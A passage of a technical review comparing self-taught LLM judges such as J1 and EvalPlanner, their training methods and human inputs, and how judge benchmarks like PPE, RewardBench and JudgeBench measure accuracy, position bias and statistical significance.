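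A judge that gives the better answer 6.5 and the worse one 6.0 earns the full reward, just as it would for 9 and 2. It therefore learns from the pair which answer should score higher, but not what a 6.5 should mean. Its scores have to be comparable across answers to the same question because it scores each answer without seeing the other.

The single-answer judge scored 53.8% on position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness, against 39.1% for the main pairwise J1 judge. Most of that lead arises because the measure counts every flip and every tie as an error, and the single-answer judge had far fewer ties than the pairwise judge had flips. Breaking the ties by coin toss would bring the single-answer judge to about 58.5%, while the pairwise judge averaged 58.8% over the two orders, so the two were about equally good at telling which answer is better on this benchmark. On JudgeBench, the single-answer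 judge would keep a lead of about four points, though that benchmark has only 350 pairs.

Averaging scores from several traces also breaks ties. Averaging over 32 traces per answer raised the 70-billion-parameter single-answer judge from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness, slightly above the 73.7% that the pairwise judge reached with a majority vote over 32 traces.

### J1 and EvalPlanner on the same pairs

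J1 and EvalPlanner share training pairs and seed models, so their scores give a fairly direct comparison of GRPO with two rounds of DPO. PPE combines the checkable pairs with human preferences from Chatbot Arena. JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval use position-consistent accuracy.

| Benchmark | Llama 8B, untrained | EvalPlanner 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B, untrained | EvalPlanner 70B | J1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
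| PPE | 55.5 | 54.1 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 68.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.2 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |

At 8 billion parameters, J1 won on every benchmark, by 3 to 12 points. EvalPlanner's DPO training at this size added 13.5 points on RewardBench but left the judge slightly worse than the untrained model on PPE and JudgeBench.

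At 70 billion parameters, J1 led by only 1.7 points on PPE and trailed by half a point on RewardBench. RewardBench should slightly favour J1, because Whitehouse and colleagues chose their final model by its score on that benchmark, whereas Saha and colleagues used held-out training pairs. The lead may be smaller partly because a stronger judge produces more unanimous groups, leaving fewer mixed ones for GRPO to learn from.

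Copying a stronger model's reasoning worked less well than practice at judging. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama on 800,000 traces from R1, its much larger reasoning model. The fine-tuned Llama scored 46.0% on JudgeBench, below the untrained Llama, though it came within two points of J1 on RM-Bench. R1 itself beat J1 on all of these benchmarks except RewardBench.

### Rewards, prompts and length

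In one variation of the recipe at 8 billion parameters, Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts. Scores fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on FollowBenchEval and from 73.4 to 70.8 on RM-Bench, but rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench. In the usual form of GRPO, the added penalty should make no difference, because subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 1 and −1 into the same advantages as 1 and 0.

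Unless J1's version of GRPO skips the division or treats unreadable verdicts differently, changes of this size must come from chance. J1's leads of three to four points on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval at 70 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence, since they amount to about 12 and 8 pairs. PPE is more reliable because it has almost 23,000 pairs, and scores on both of its parts changed by less than half a point in the same experiment.

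J1's default prompt calls for criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. An alternative modelled on EvalPlanner has the judge write a plan and then carry it out. The two prompts gave similar results, with 85.7 and 85.8 on RewardBench. Even with the planning prompt, the J1 judge scored 59.1 on PPE's human preferences and 58.9 on its checkable pairs, compared with 55.5 and 52.8 for EvalPlanner. At this size, J1's advantage therefore came from its training, not a better prompt.

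Longer reasoning didn't help by itself. During training, most pairwise judges' traces settled at around 500 tokens, and the single-answer judge's at 300 to 400, since it has nothing to compare. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a bonus for more varied word choice, the judge wrote longer, more repetitive traces and its scores fell on all six measures, including from 85.7 to 84.1 on RewardBench. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point had mixed effects.

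Asking for scores, or for both scores and a verdict, instead of a verdict alone also made little difference. Majority voting over 32 traces added 1.5 points on PPE for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Is the gain from wrong traces or from fresh ones?

GRPO differs from copying mainly in that it uses wrong traces and keeps drawing new traces. The wrong traces probably matter less than one might expect, because the probabilities of all possible traces add up to one, so strengthening the right ones already weakens the rest. If the judge drew fresh traces at every step, training on all the right ones would on average push the model in the same direction as GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the group's average reward mainly makes each update less noisy. But fine-tuning usually takes many steps on traces from an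 older version of the model, where this argument no longer holds.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using a counting task. Each problem requires filtering and transforming a range of integers, then computing a single number such as their sum. Chaudhry trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 73 problems it could sometimes solve. On new problems, the model scored 67.3% before training, 66.9% after fine-tuning on correct solutions, and 77.8% after GRPO. The comparison favored fine-tuning, since Chaudhry tried nine settings for it and only one for GRPO.

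Refreshing the solutions three times raised the fine-tuned model to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap. GRPO drew new solutions 300 times, so more frequent refreshing might have closed more of it. The experiment shows that fresh samples help, but not how much the wrong solutions contribute. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments with judges, repeated rounds of training a judge to copy its own traces raised UltraFeedback accuracy if it had started with GPT-4's traces, but didn't help if it had started with its own.

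Most of GRPO's gain on the counting task came from hard problems. But the untrained model already solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and GRPO didn't increase that number. It made the model reliable on problems it had previously solved only occasionally. This kind of improvement is riskier in judging, because a rare success is more likely to be a lucky guess when there are only two possible verdicts.

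Liang and colleagues trained judges on human-labelled pairs, using either fine-tuning or GRPO. Over five benchmarks, fine-tuning lowered the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge by 0.8 points, and GRPO raised it by 1.2. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 0.2 points with fine-tuning and gained 1.6 with GRPO. The smaller judge's loss came almost entirely from JudgeBench, where fine-tuning cut its score from 50.0 to 43.7. Fine-tuning did about as well as GRPO on the other four benchmarks, so its failure was less widespread than the average suggests.

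The best evidence for copying comes from a far larger training run. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, trained judges called FARE on 2.5 million examples, including human annotations, model annotations and synthetic data. For each batch, the latest judge wrote four traces per example, and the researchers fine-tuned it on one correct trace. FARE-8B scored 55.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 42.0% for J1 at the same size, and FARE-20B scored 64.3%, compared with 60.0% for the 70-billion-parameter J1.

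But FARE's starting models were much stronger. The model behind FARE-8B scored 48.3% on JudgeBench before this training, already above the finished J1 judge, and FARE-20B started at 59.4%. Training added 7.4 and 4.9 points, while J1's training added 9.7 and 11.4 with about 22,000 pairs. Xu and colleagues chose copying because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is hard to keep stable on millions of examples, and their results show that copying can produce an excellent judge when labels are plentiful. With only about 20,000 constructed pairs, GRPO looks like the better choice for a small judge, but at 70 billion parameters its advantage over DPO is slight.

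## How much human input is left?

The roughly 20,000 constructed pairs used to train EvalPlanner and J1 contain no human preference labels, and neither do the pairs used to train the judge from Wang and colleagues. Human input still came in elsewhere. People wrote many of the instructions, Meta's annotators had already shaped the seed models, and some teams used their test benchmarks to choose which version of a model to keep.

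The table lists the source of each ingredient. J-Zero, from Chu and colleagues, trains a judge together with the models whose answers it scores. That judge is a scalar reward model, so it produces no reasoning traces.

| System | Instructions | Answers | Labels | Traces | Starting weights | Model selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | WildChat users | Mixtral | Altered instructions | Mixtral in round one, then the judge | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Held-out pairs |
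| Saha and colleagues | WildChat users, MATH | Mixtral | Altered instructions, gold answers for MATH | The judge | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 300 held-out pairs |
| *J1* | WildChat users, MATH | Mixtral | Altered instructions, gold answers for MATH | The judge | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | RewardBench |
| Lin and colleagues | Existing image datasets | The seed model | Inserted errors, majority answers | The judge | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct | Both test benchmarks |
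| Chu and colleagues | A model in the loop | Models in the loop | How each answer was produced | None | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | The reported benchmarks |

### Instructions, prompts and Mixtral

A label made by altering an instruction only makes sense if someone originally asked for something specific, such as an egg with a runny yolk. These requests are human input, but they are easy to collect because people type them for their own purposes and any company with a popular chatbot accumulates them.

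People also wrote the judging prompt, including its list of criteria. Wang and colleagues trained their judge with the standard prompt from MT-Bench and RewardBench, so the prompt wording was the same in training and testing. Some of the judge's gain may come from this match.

Mixtral wrote the traces for round one as well as the answers, so that round was distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Using Mixtral wasn't essential, because the judge also improved when Llama generated the synthetic data itself. It also isn't obvious that Mixtral was the stronger model, so calling the round "distillation from a stronger teacher" would be an overstatement.

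EvalPlanner depends less on Mixtral. Llama wrote all the plans and traces, and Mixtral supplied only the answers.

### The seed model already knew what people prefer

Every Llama seed in the table is an "Instruct" model, which Meta had tuned, partly on human preference annotations, to follow instructions and give answers people like. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their approach needs a capable seed that is "already reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences".

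RewardBench scores give a rough idea of how much the seed model contributes. Guessing would score about 50, the seed scored 75.4, and the final judge scored 88.3. The seed therefore already had about two-thirds of the final judge's lead over guessing before self-training began. For the 8-billion-parameter J1, which went from 69.5 to 85.7, the share is 55%. Not all of the seed's lead comes from preference tuning, because a model also learns a lot about good and bad answers from ordinary text.

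The Safety scores are more informative. That category partly tests whether a judge prefers a refusal when a request is dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained only on prompts classed as reasoning, with labels based on which answer fits the instruction. Such pairs contain little information about which requests a chatbot should refuse, yet the Safety score rose from 69.2 to 91.5. Most likely, Llama had already learned this from Meta's tuning, and practice at judging made it apply the knowledge more reliably, perhaps with some help from Mixtral's traces. But such gains aren't automatic, since the vision-language judge's Safety score barely changed.

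If that explanation is right, a self-taught judge partly reuses old preference labels. The method is still useful to a team that already has a tuned model and doesn't want to buy more data, but it's less promising where no such labels ever existed.

### Gold answers for mathematics

About a fifth of the training pairs for EvalPlanner and J1 come from MATH, which includes gold answers. These answers are outside supervision, even though they differ from preference labels in recording what is true rather than what somebody liked. They give the judge information that neither Llama nor Mixtral had to work out.

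J1's results on PPE Correctness, which includes MATH problems, give some indication of how much the gold answers helped. The 70-billion-parameter judge gained 12.9 points on the MATH pairs (from 73.1 to 86.0) and between 4.7 and 6.9 points on the four other sources. The 8-billion-parameter judge, however, gained more on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions across many subjects, than on MATH. So either the gold answers also helped outside mathematics, or much of the improvement came from something else.

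Majority answers might be able to replace gold answers. The vision-language judge did better with majority answers, but its questions were probably easier for the model than competition mathematics, where the majority answer will often be wrong.

### Choosing the final model by its test score

Training produces many versions of a model, and somebody has to choose one. Saha and colleagues saved a version every 100 steps, up to 1,000 steps, and compared the versions on 150 WildChat pairs and 150 MATH pairs, each shown in both orders. This comparison uses no benchmark labels and requires almost no resources.

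*J1* instead selects its models by overall accuracy on RewardBench, one of the benchmarks on which it reports results. The benchmark's labels never enter an update, but they still influence which judge the reader sees. Suppose ten saved versions are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 85.7%, and their errors on RewardBench's 3,000 or so pairs are independent. The standard error of each score is

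√(0.857 × 0.143 / 3,000) ≈ 0.64 points

and the best of ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, or one point. In reality the inflation is probably smaller, because versions of the same model tend to fail on the same pairs. Selection can't explain a gain of 16 points, then, but it could easily explain a lead of half a point over a rival. On a benchmark as small as JudgeBench, with 350 pairs, the same procedure could add about four points.

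Lin and colleagues stopped training when performance on their two test benchmarks plateaued, which they define as less than 1% relative improvement over three consecutive rounds on either benchmark. Human judgement directly influenced this decision through the benchmarks' labels. The labels in Multimodal RewardBench come from known correct answers or expert annotators, and VL-RewardBench combines labels that people verified with labels from AI models. Stopping one round earlier would have produced a judge that scored five points lower on VL-RewardBench, because the score dipped in round three.

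J-Zero stops training when the average score on either of two groups of benchmarks starts to fall, and keeps the model from just before the fall. These benchmarks test the policy, not the judge, but Chu and colleagues also use them to report their results. They also applied the rule to the rival methods, so one unlucky round can end a run that would have recovered. Under a similar rule, the vision-language judge would have stopped at round two and never reached its best score.

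### What went into J-Zero's judge

The "Zero" in J-Zero refers to the absence of data from outside the training loop. The policies start without preference tuning, from Qwen3 base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The judge, however, starts from an existing reward model that people put a lot of work into.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, human annotators checked some under a strict protocol. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. A group of strong language models labelled further pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After each round, the team looked for new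 pairs similar to those the current reward model had got wrong.

No annotators took part in the second stage. But the team trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it to check whether the labels on the remaining millions were believable, so human judgement was indirectly applied to far more pairs than people read.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also measured what human work contributed in one round of the first stage. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, careful human checking helped much more than quick judgments. Annotators with the full protocol and its tools added 3.2 points to a starting score of 71.0, while those who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4.

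Most of J-Zero's improvement doesn't require further training of this judge. Averaged over the two groups of benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 27.2 before training, 34.5 with the Skywork judge frozen, and 37.6 with the judge learning alongside it. About 70% of the gain therefore came with a frozen judge that had already learned from human-checked preferences. Chu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the judge began as an off-the-shelf model. Their conclusion that the judge keeps pace "without external data or human feedback" is true of the loop but not of the judge's earlier training.

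### Three claims that sound alike

Papers in this area make at least three different claims, and it's easy to read one as another:

- The training loop uses no human preference labels.
- No human supervision shaped the judge at any stage.
- No stronger model acted as a teacher.

A team can avoid using a stronger teacher and still rely on human annotators. *S2J* (2025) describes its training as "self-evolving" and free of distillation from more powerful models, but its training data include human preferences from HelpSteer3, and it uses a Skywork-Reward-V2 model as an auxiliary source of scores.

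| System | No preference labels in the loop | No human supervision at any stage | No stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Debatable, since Mixtral wrote the first traces |
| Saha and colleagues | Yes, but with gold answers | No | Yes for traces, though Mixtral wrote the answers |
| *J1* | Yes, but with gold answers | No | Yes for traces, though Mixtral wrote the answers |
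| Lin and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chu and colleagues | Yes | No | Only within the loop |
| *S2J* | No | No | Claimed, but with an outside reward model |

Lin and colleagues have the strongest claim to using no teacher, because a single 11-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, made some of them worse and judged the results. Whether J-Zero had a teacher depends on whether its first judge is counted, since strong language models labelled much of that judge's training data.

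### Can a judge start from a base model?

Every entry in the middle column is "No". A different entry would require a judge built from a base model that has had no instruction or preference tuning.

The closest experiment is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization, has a base model search for a set of labels that the model judges to fit together, then train on them. The researchers tested this with Llama 3 base models on checking solutions to school mathematics, telling true answers from false ones, and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Training on the model's own labels matched training on the correct labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. The researchers also trained a reward model this way and used it in reinforcement learning for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet.

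That is fairly strong evidence that a base model already contains much of what preference labels would teach it. The knowledge still comes from the people who wrote its training text, but nobody had to compare answers to train the judge.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the method to ethics. The method labels 4,000 examples, and a Mistral-based reward model trained on them labels the rest of the data. A final reward model then trains on all of it. This final model reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy on moral judgments, close to that of a reward model trained with human supervision. Whether this counts as free of human supervision depends on whether the Mistral model had itself been preference-tuned.

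Neither experiment tests a self-taught judge in the sense used here, because both train on labels the model settled on, with no constructed pairs. Coherent labels also may not reflect quality, since labels that consistently favour the longer answer are coherent too. Constructed labels are better in this respect because they tie "better" to the user's instruction.

The obvious next experiment is to run Wang and colleagues' loop from a base model and measure how much of the 12.9-point gain remains. But a base model may not follow a judging prompt without a few worked examples, which a person would have to write. Chu and colleagues suggest a similar experiment as future work, with one base model serving as judge, policy and task generator.

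## What do the benchmarks for judges measure?

A benchmark for judges is a collection of pairs of answers, each with a label marking the better one, and a judge's score is the share of labels it agrees with. The meaning of the score depends on whether the labels mark the answer people liked more or the answer that is correct.

### Preference or correctness?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, a benchmark with one part for human preference and one for correctness. The preference part comes from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Suppose a user asks for a short speech for a colleague's retirement. One anonymous model writes three warm sentences, and another writes a longer speech with two jokes. The user votes for the longer speech, and that vote becomes the label, though another user might have chosen the shorter one.

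*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests correctness with items such as one about Schrödinger's cat. The right answer says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. One wrong answer is identical except that it says "entanglement", and another makes the same mistake but adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A scalar reward model gave the three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so it barely distinguished the first two and scored the longer wrong answer highest.

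A perfect judge could score 100% on items with a definite correct answer, but not on votes that vary from person to person. The best entry on PPE's preference part, an ensemble of judges, matched 68.6% of the votes. Agreement also depends on the topic. Wang and colleagues report that on MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 82.9% of coding comparisons but only 70.4% of writing comparisons, where taste presumably matters more.

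### Where the answers and labels come from

Three other benchmarks appear often in work on judges. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) draws largely on earlier test sets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with mostly new prompts. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses difficult questions that GPT-4o answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

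| Benchmark | Size | Who or what wrote the answers | What decides the better answer | How scores are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench agreement | 80 questions | Several chatbots | Human graders | Share of verdicts matched, usually without ties |
| PPE Human Preference | 16,038 pairs | 20 chat models | Votes by 6,120 people | Share of votes matched, without ties |
| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Four models | Gold answers, unit tests and other programs | Mean of five sources |
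| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Various models and people | How the pair was made, with human checks | Mean of four sections |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, usually four answers each | 20 models and some people | Depends on the domain | Mean of six domains |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Mostly GPT-4o | Gold answers, unit tests and human checks | Mean of four domains |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | GPT-4o | Gold answers and unit tests | Share of pairs, using both orders |
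| FollowBenchEval | 205 pairs | The same model for both answers | Whether an answer meets every constraint | Share of pairs right in both orders |

RewardBench 2 sets its labels in several ways. Programs check precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". For mathematics, Malik and colleagues used majority answers and then checked every item by hand. They required two language models to agree for factual accuracy, and combined written rubrics with human annotation for safety. The judge usually has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The Ties domain instead contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge should rate all the right answers above any wrong one, without strongly favouring any one of them.

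RM-Bench has three versions of each right and wrong answer: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. Three are "hard" because the wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the right one, and three are "easy" because the right answer is. The top reward model in the original results got 89.0% of the easy comparisons right, but only 46.6% of the hard ones.

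A high score on hard comparisons can also come from the opposite bias, so readers need to compare it with the score on easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model used as a reward model, scored 69.4% on hard comparisons and 57.5% on easy ones, which suggests that it favours short, plain answers.

### Test pairs that resemble the training pairs

RewardBench's Chat Hard section has 456 pairs, and in 226 of them the worse answer responds to a similar but different prompt. Self-taught judges train on pairs made in much the same way. Wang and colleagues' judge improved mostly in Chat Hard in its later training, so some of that improvement may be skill at judging this one type of pair. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on coding pairs, which were also made with altered instructions, lowered the Chat Hard score.

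RewardBench 2 has a similar domain called Focus, with 495 prompts. Malik and colleagues had a language model slightly rewrite each prompt to produce off-topic answers. It's worth checking whether a self-taught judge also improves in the other sections of both benchmarks.

A judge's score also depends on how the benchmark averages its categories. RewardBench 2 gives its 160 prompts on precise instructions the same total weight as the 495 in Focus, so each precise-instruction prompt counts about three times as much as a Focus prompt. In RM-Bench, 129 chat prompts make up a quarter of the final score.

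RewardBench's original average also included a fifth section of older preference data, at half weight. The seed model's score of 75.4 in Wang and colleagues' results includes that section, but their trained judges' scores are plain averages of the other four. On those four sections the seed model scores about 76.1, so the like-for-like gain from self-training is 12.3 points, not 12.9. GPT-4's score in the same comparison also includes the fifth section, and would rise from 84.3 to 85.9 without it.

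### The order of the answers

RewardBench doesn't fix which answer the judge sees first. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues tested their final judge with the better answer always first and with it always second. The judge scored 85.5% in the first case and 91.1% in the second, so it leaned towards the second answer. They recommend reporting the average, 88.3%.

That average doesn't show how often the verdict changes with the order. The judge is right in both orders on at least 76.6% of pairs (85.5 + 91.1 − 100) and at most 85.5%, so its position-consistent accuracy is below the headline score.

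A judge can have similar accuracy in both orders of the answers and still give inconsistent verdicts. On HelpSteer2, the final judge was right 71.6% of the time in one order and 70.3% in the other, but it was right in both orders only 60.6% of the time. Errors that favoured the first answer mostly cancelled out errors that favoured the second. Some verdicts may have changed for reasons other than order, because the judge sampled its words partly at random on this benchmark and could have reached a different verdict even on an identical input.

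JudgeBench shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders. It counts a pair as correct if the judge picks the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. GPT-4o scores 50.9% with a simple prompt, which Tan and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing. That description is too harsh, because random guessing is right in both orders on only 25% of pairs.

The order of the answers can't affect a scalar reward model, so one that assigned random scores would get 50%. Tan and colleagues report 59–64% for reward models and 56.6% for GPT-4o with a better prompt. Some of that difference may come from reward models being unaffected by order rather than being better at recognising correct answers.

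### How big does a lead have to be?

If a judge's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent pairs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table applies this to several scores. The RewardBench and RewardBench 2 margins allow for the weighting of their sections, and the second is approximate because Ties isn't scored by simple accuracy.

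| Benchmark | Score | Items | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 60% | 350 | ±5.1 |
| JudgeBench, coding only | 60% | 42 | ±15 |
| FollowBenchEval | 69% | 205 | ±6.3 |
| RewardBench | 88.3% | 2,985 | ±1.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | 1,865 | ±2.1 |

Two judges tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely, because only the pairs on which they disagree count. At 70 billion parameters, *J1* beat EvalPlanner by 12 pairs on JudgeBench. If they disagreed on 80 pairs, J1 was right on 46 and EvalPlanner on 34, and equally good judges would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time. If they disagreed on only 30 pairs, the split was 21 to 9, and equally good judges would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. Readers could tell which case applies if papers published the verdicts for each pair, or at least the number of disagreements.

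A benchmark can also contain less information than its number of comparisons suggests, because comparisons that share a prompt are not independent. PPE Correctness has about 12,800 pairs, five from each prompt, and a judge that misunderstands a prompt will probably get several of the five wrong. The nine comparisons per prompt in RM-Bench are related in the same way.

### Wrong labels

Liu, Yao and colleagues provide some evidence of how often constructed labels fail. For RM-Bench's chat section, they had GPT-4o answer 519 questions and then put factual errors into the answers. Human annotators checked that each original answer was correct and that the altered one contained an error. About two-thirds of the pairs failed this check, leaving 183, and the final benchmark has 129 chat prompts. Wang and colleagues altered instructions instead of inserting errors, so this failure rate doesn't carry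 over to their training data, but it is a good reason to have people check a sample of constructed pairs.

Tan and colleagues found that their automatic answer checkers also made mistakes, marking some correct solutions wrong because of minor formatting differences. A judge could then match the label by noticing the odd format. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini check each solution separately and removed the cases where it disagreed with the automatic checker.

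A correct final answer can also be a lucky guess. Much of JudgeBench comes from MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions have up to ten options, and a question qualifies even if GPT-4o answered it correctly only once. The "better" answer may therefore pick the right letter but give nonsensical reasoning. Frick and colleagues reduce this risk in PPE by dropping most prompts that a model answered correctly less than 10% of the time.

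When language models label a benchmark's answers, a judge may score well by making the same mistakes they do. This could affect the factual part of RewardBench 2, where two models had to agree on each label and people only spot-checked the results.

The ranking of judges also depends on which model wrote the answers. On JudgeBench's GPT-4o answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and GPT-4o 56.6%. Tan and colleagues then made 270 pairs from Claude's answers, and the order reversed, with Claude at 44.8% and GPT-4o at 53.9%. A model evidently has trouble spotting its own mistakes, so it is unfair to compare it with other judges on answers it wrote.

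### Leaked questions and high scores

RewardBench reuses public data, some of which developers also use for training. Tan and colleagues report that the strongest model reached 97% on the benchmark's mathematics and coding pairs. They suspect contamination because the mathematics pairs come from PRM800K, a popular training set for reward models. The two answers in each mathematics pair may also be easy to tell apart by style, because one is a reference answer and the other is an incorrect answer from a model.

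Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on it, for instance by using the benchmark to choose their final model, as J1's developers did with RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated less closely for outside models than for their own. They see this as a possible sign that outside developers had tuned their models to the first version.

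Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid the problem. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased requests from chatbot users. PPE's preference part can be refreshed with new votes. JudgeBench draws some of its questions from regularly updated collections, but its own 350 pairs have been public since 2024.

Malik and colleagues list a top RewardBench 2 score of 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar reward model that J-Zero's judge starts from. The best language-model judge, LMUnit, scored 82.1, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9% with its highest reasoning setting and got all 42 coding pairs right, so the coding pairs were already too easy for the best models in 2025.

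These standings are out of date. Malik and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, for example, while Chu and colleagues were using Opus 4.8 by 2026. Results from 2026 can't always be added to the older tables. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tests judges on RewardBench 2 but omits Ties and reserves 100 cases from each of the other domains to develop its method, leaving 1,263 test cases, only 60 of them on precise instructions. An average over those cases isn't comparable with the 84.1 above, so the 2025 figures are at best a rough lower bound for today's leading judges.

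### Does a higher score lead to a better policy?

A judge can help train a policy, and it can also improve the policy's answers without changing the policy. In this second use, called best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the judge picks one.

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose. A larger N can lead to worse choices, though, as Frick and colleagues found for many reward models on one set of coding problems. This is presumably because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a bad answer that the model overrates.

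Benchmark scores are much less closely linked to the results of training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that averaged around 60 on the nine tests.

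The policy often failed to improve when the reward model came from a different starting model, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. The policy also did worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of just using the top-scoring one.

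Frick and colleagues used human votes to test how well reward models work for training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them. The researchers used each reward model's scores to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. Chatbot Arena users compared the trained copies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes. The best copy scored 1216 and the original Llama 1178. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original, though by less than the margin of error.

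Accuracy on PPE's preference part was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. This is encouraging but very uncertain, because with only nine policies the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so it is more likely that the best one did well partly by luck. The test also favours human preference over correctness, because the benchmark and the final votes both came from Chatbot Arena.

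RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the same results. This suggests that score differences near the top of that table predict little about training. It doesn't show that low scores are better in general, because all nine reward models were popular, high-scoring ones. JudgeBench scores don't always match the training results either. InternLM2-20B-Reward beat the 7-billion-parameter version on JudgeBench by 63.4% to 59.4%, but the policy trained with the smaller model scored higher with voters, 1204 to 1173.

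A reward model's weakest area may matter more than its average. Frick and colleagues found that the correlation with training results rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the categories in which each reward model did worst. They attribute this to a policy's ability to exploit any weak spot during training. How well a reward model reproduced the human ranking of 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the training results, so a judge that works well for leaderboards may be a poor choice for training.

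Liu, Yao and colleagues report that RM-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance after PPO training, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The evidence comes from only four reward models, and the result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

Frick and colleagues ran their training experiments with scalar reward models, which may behave differently from judges that write out their reasoning. But Lai and colleagues compared two judges that do write out their reasoning and found that they had nearly equal accuracy but opposite effects on the policy, which supports the same conclusion.

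## Do self-taught judges match judges trained on human preferences?

In the closest comparison, from 2024, Wang and colleagues reran their loop from the same seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but replaced the synthetic pairs with pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations. The judge still wrote its own reasoning traces, but the filter now checked its verdicts against human labels. After one round, the judge trained on human labels scored 85.6 on RewardBench, compared with 83.9 for the synthetic judge. It peaked at 87.0 in rounds three and four, while the synthetic judge kept improving and reached 88.3 in round five.

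Nvidia had also trained a scalar reward model on HelpSteer2, starting from a Llama 3 model of the same size. It scored 88.8, slightly above both judges. The table gives the scores by section.

| Model | Labels | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, round 5 | Constructed | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Judge, round 3 | HelpSteer2 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
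| Judge, round 4 | HelpSteer2 | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |
| Scalar reward model | HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

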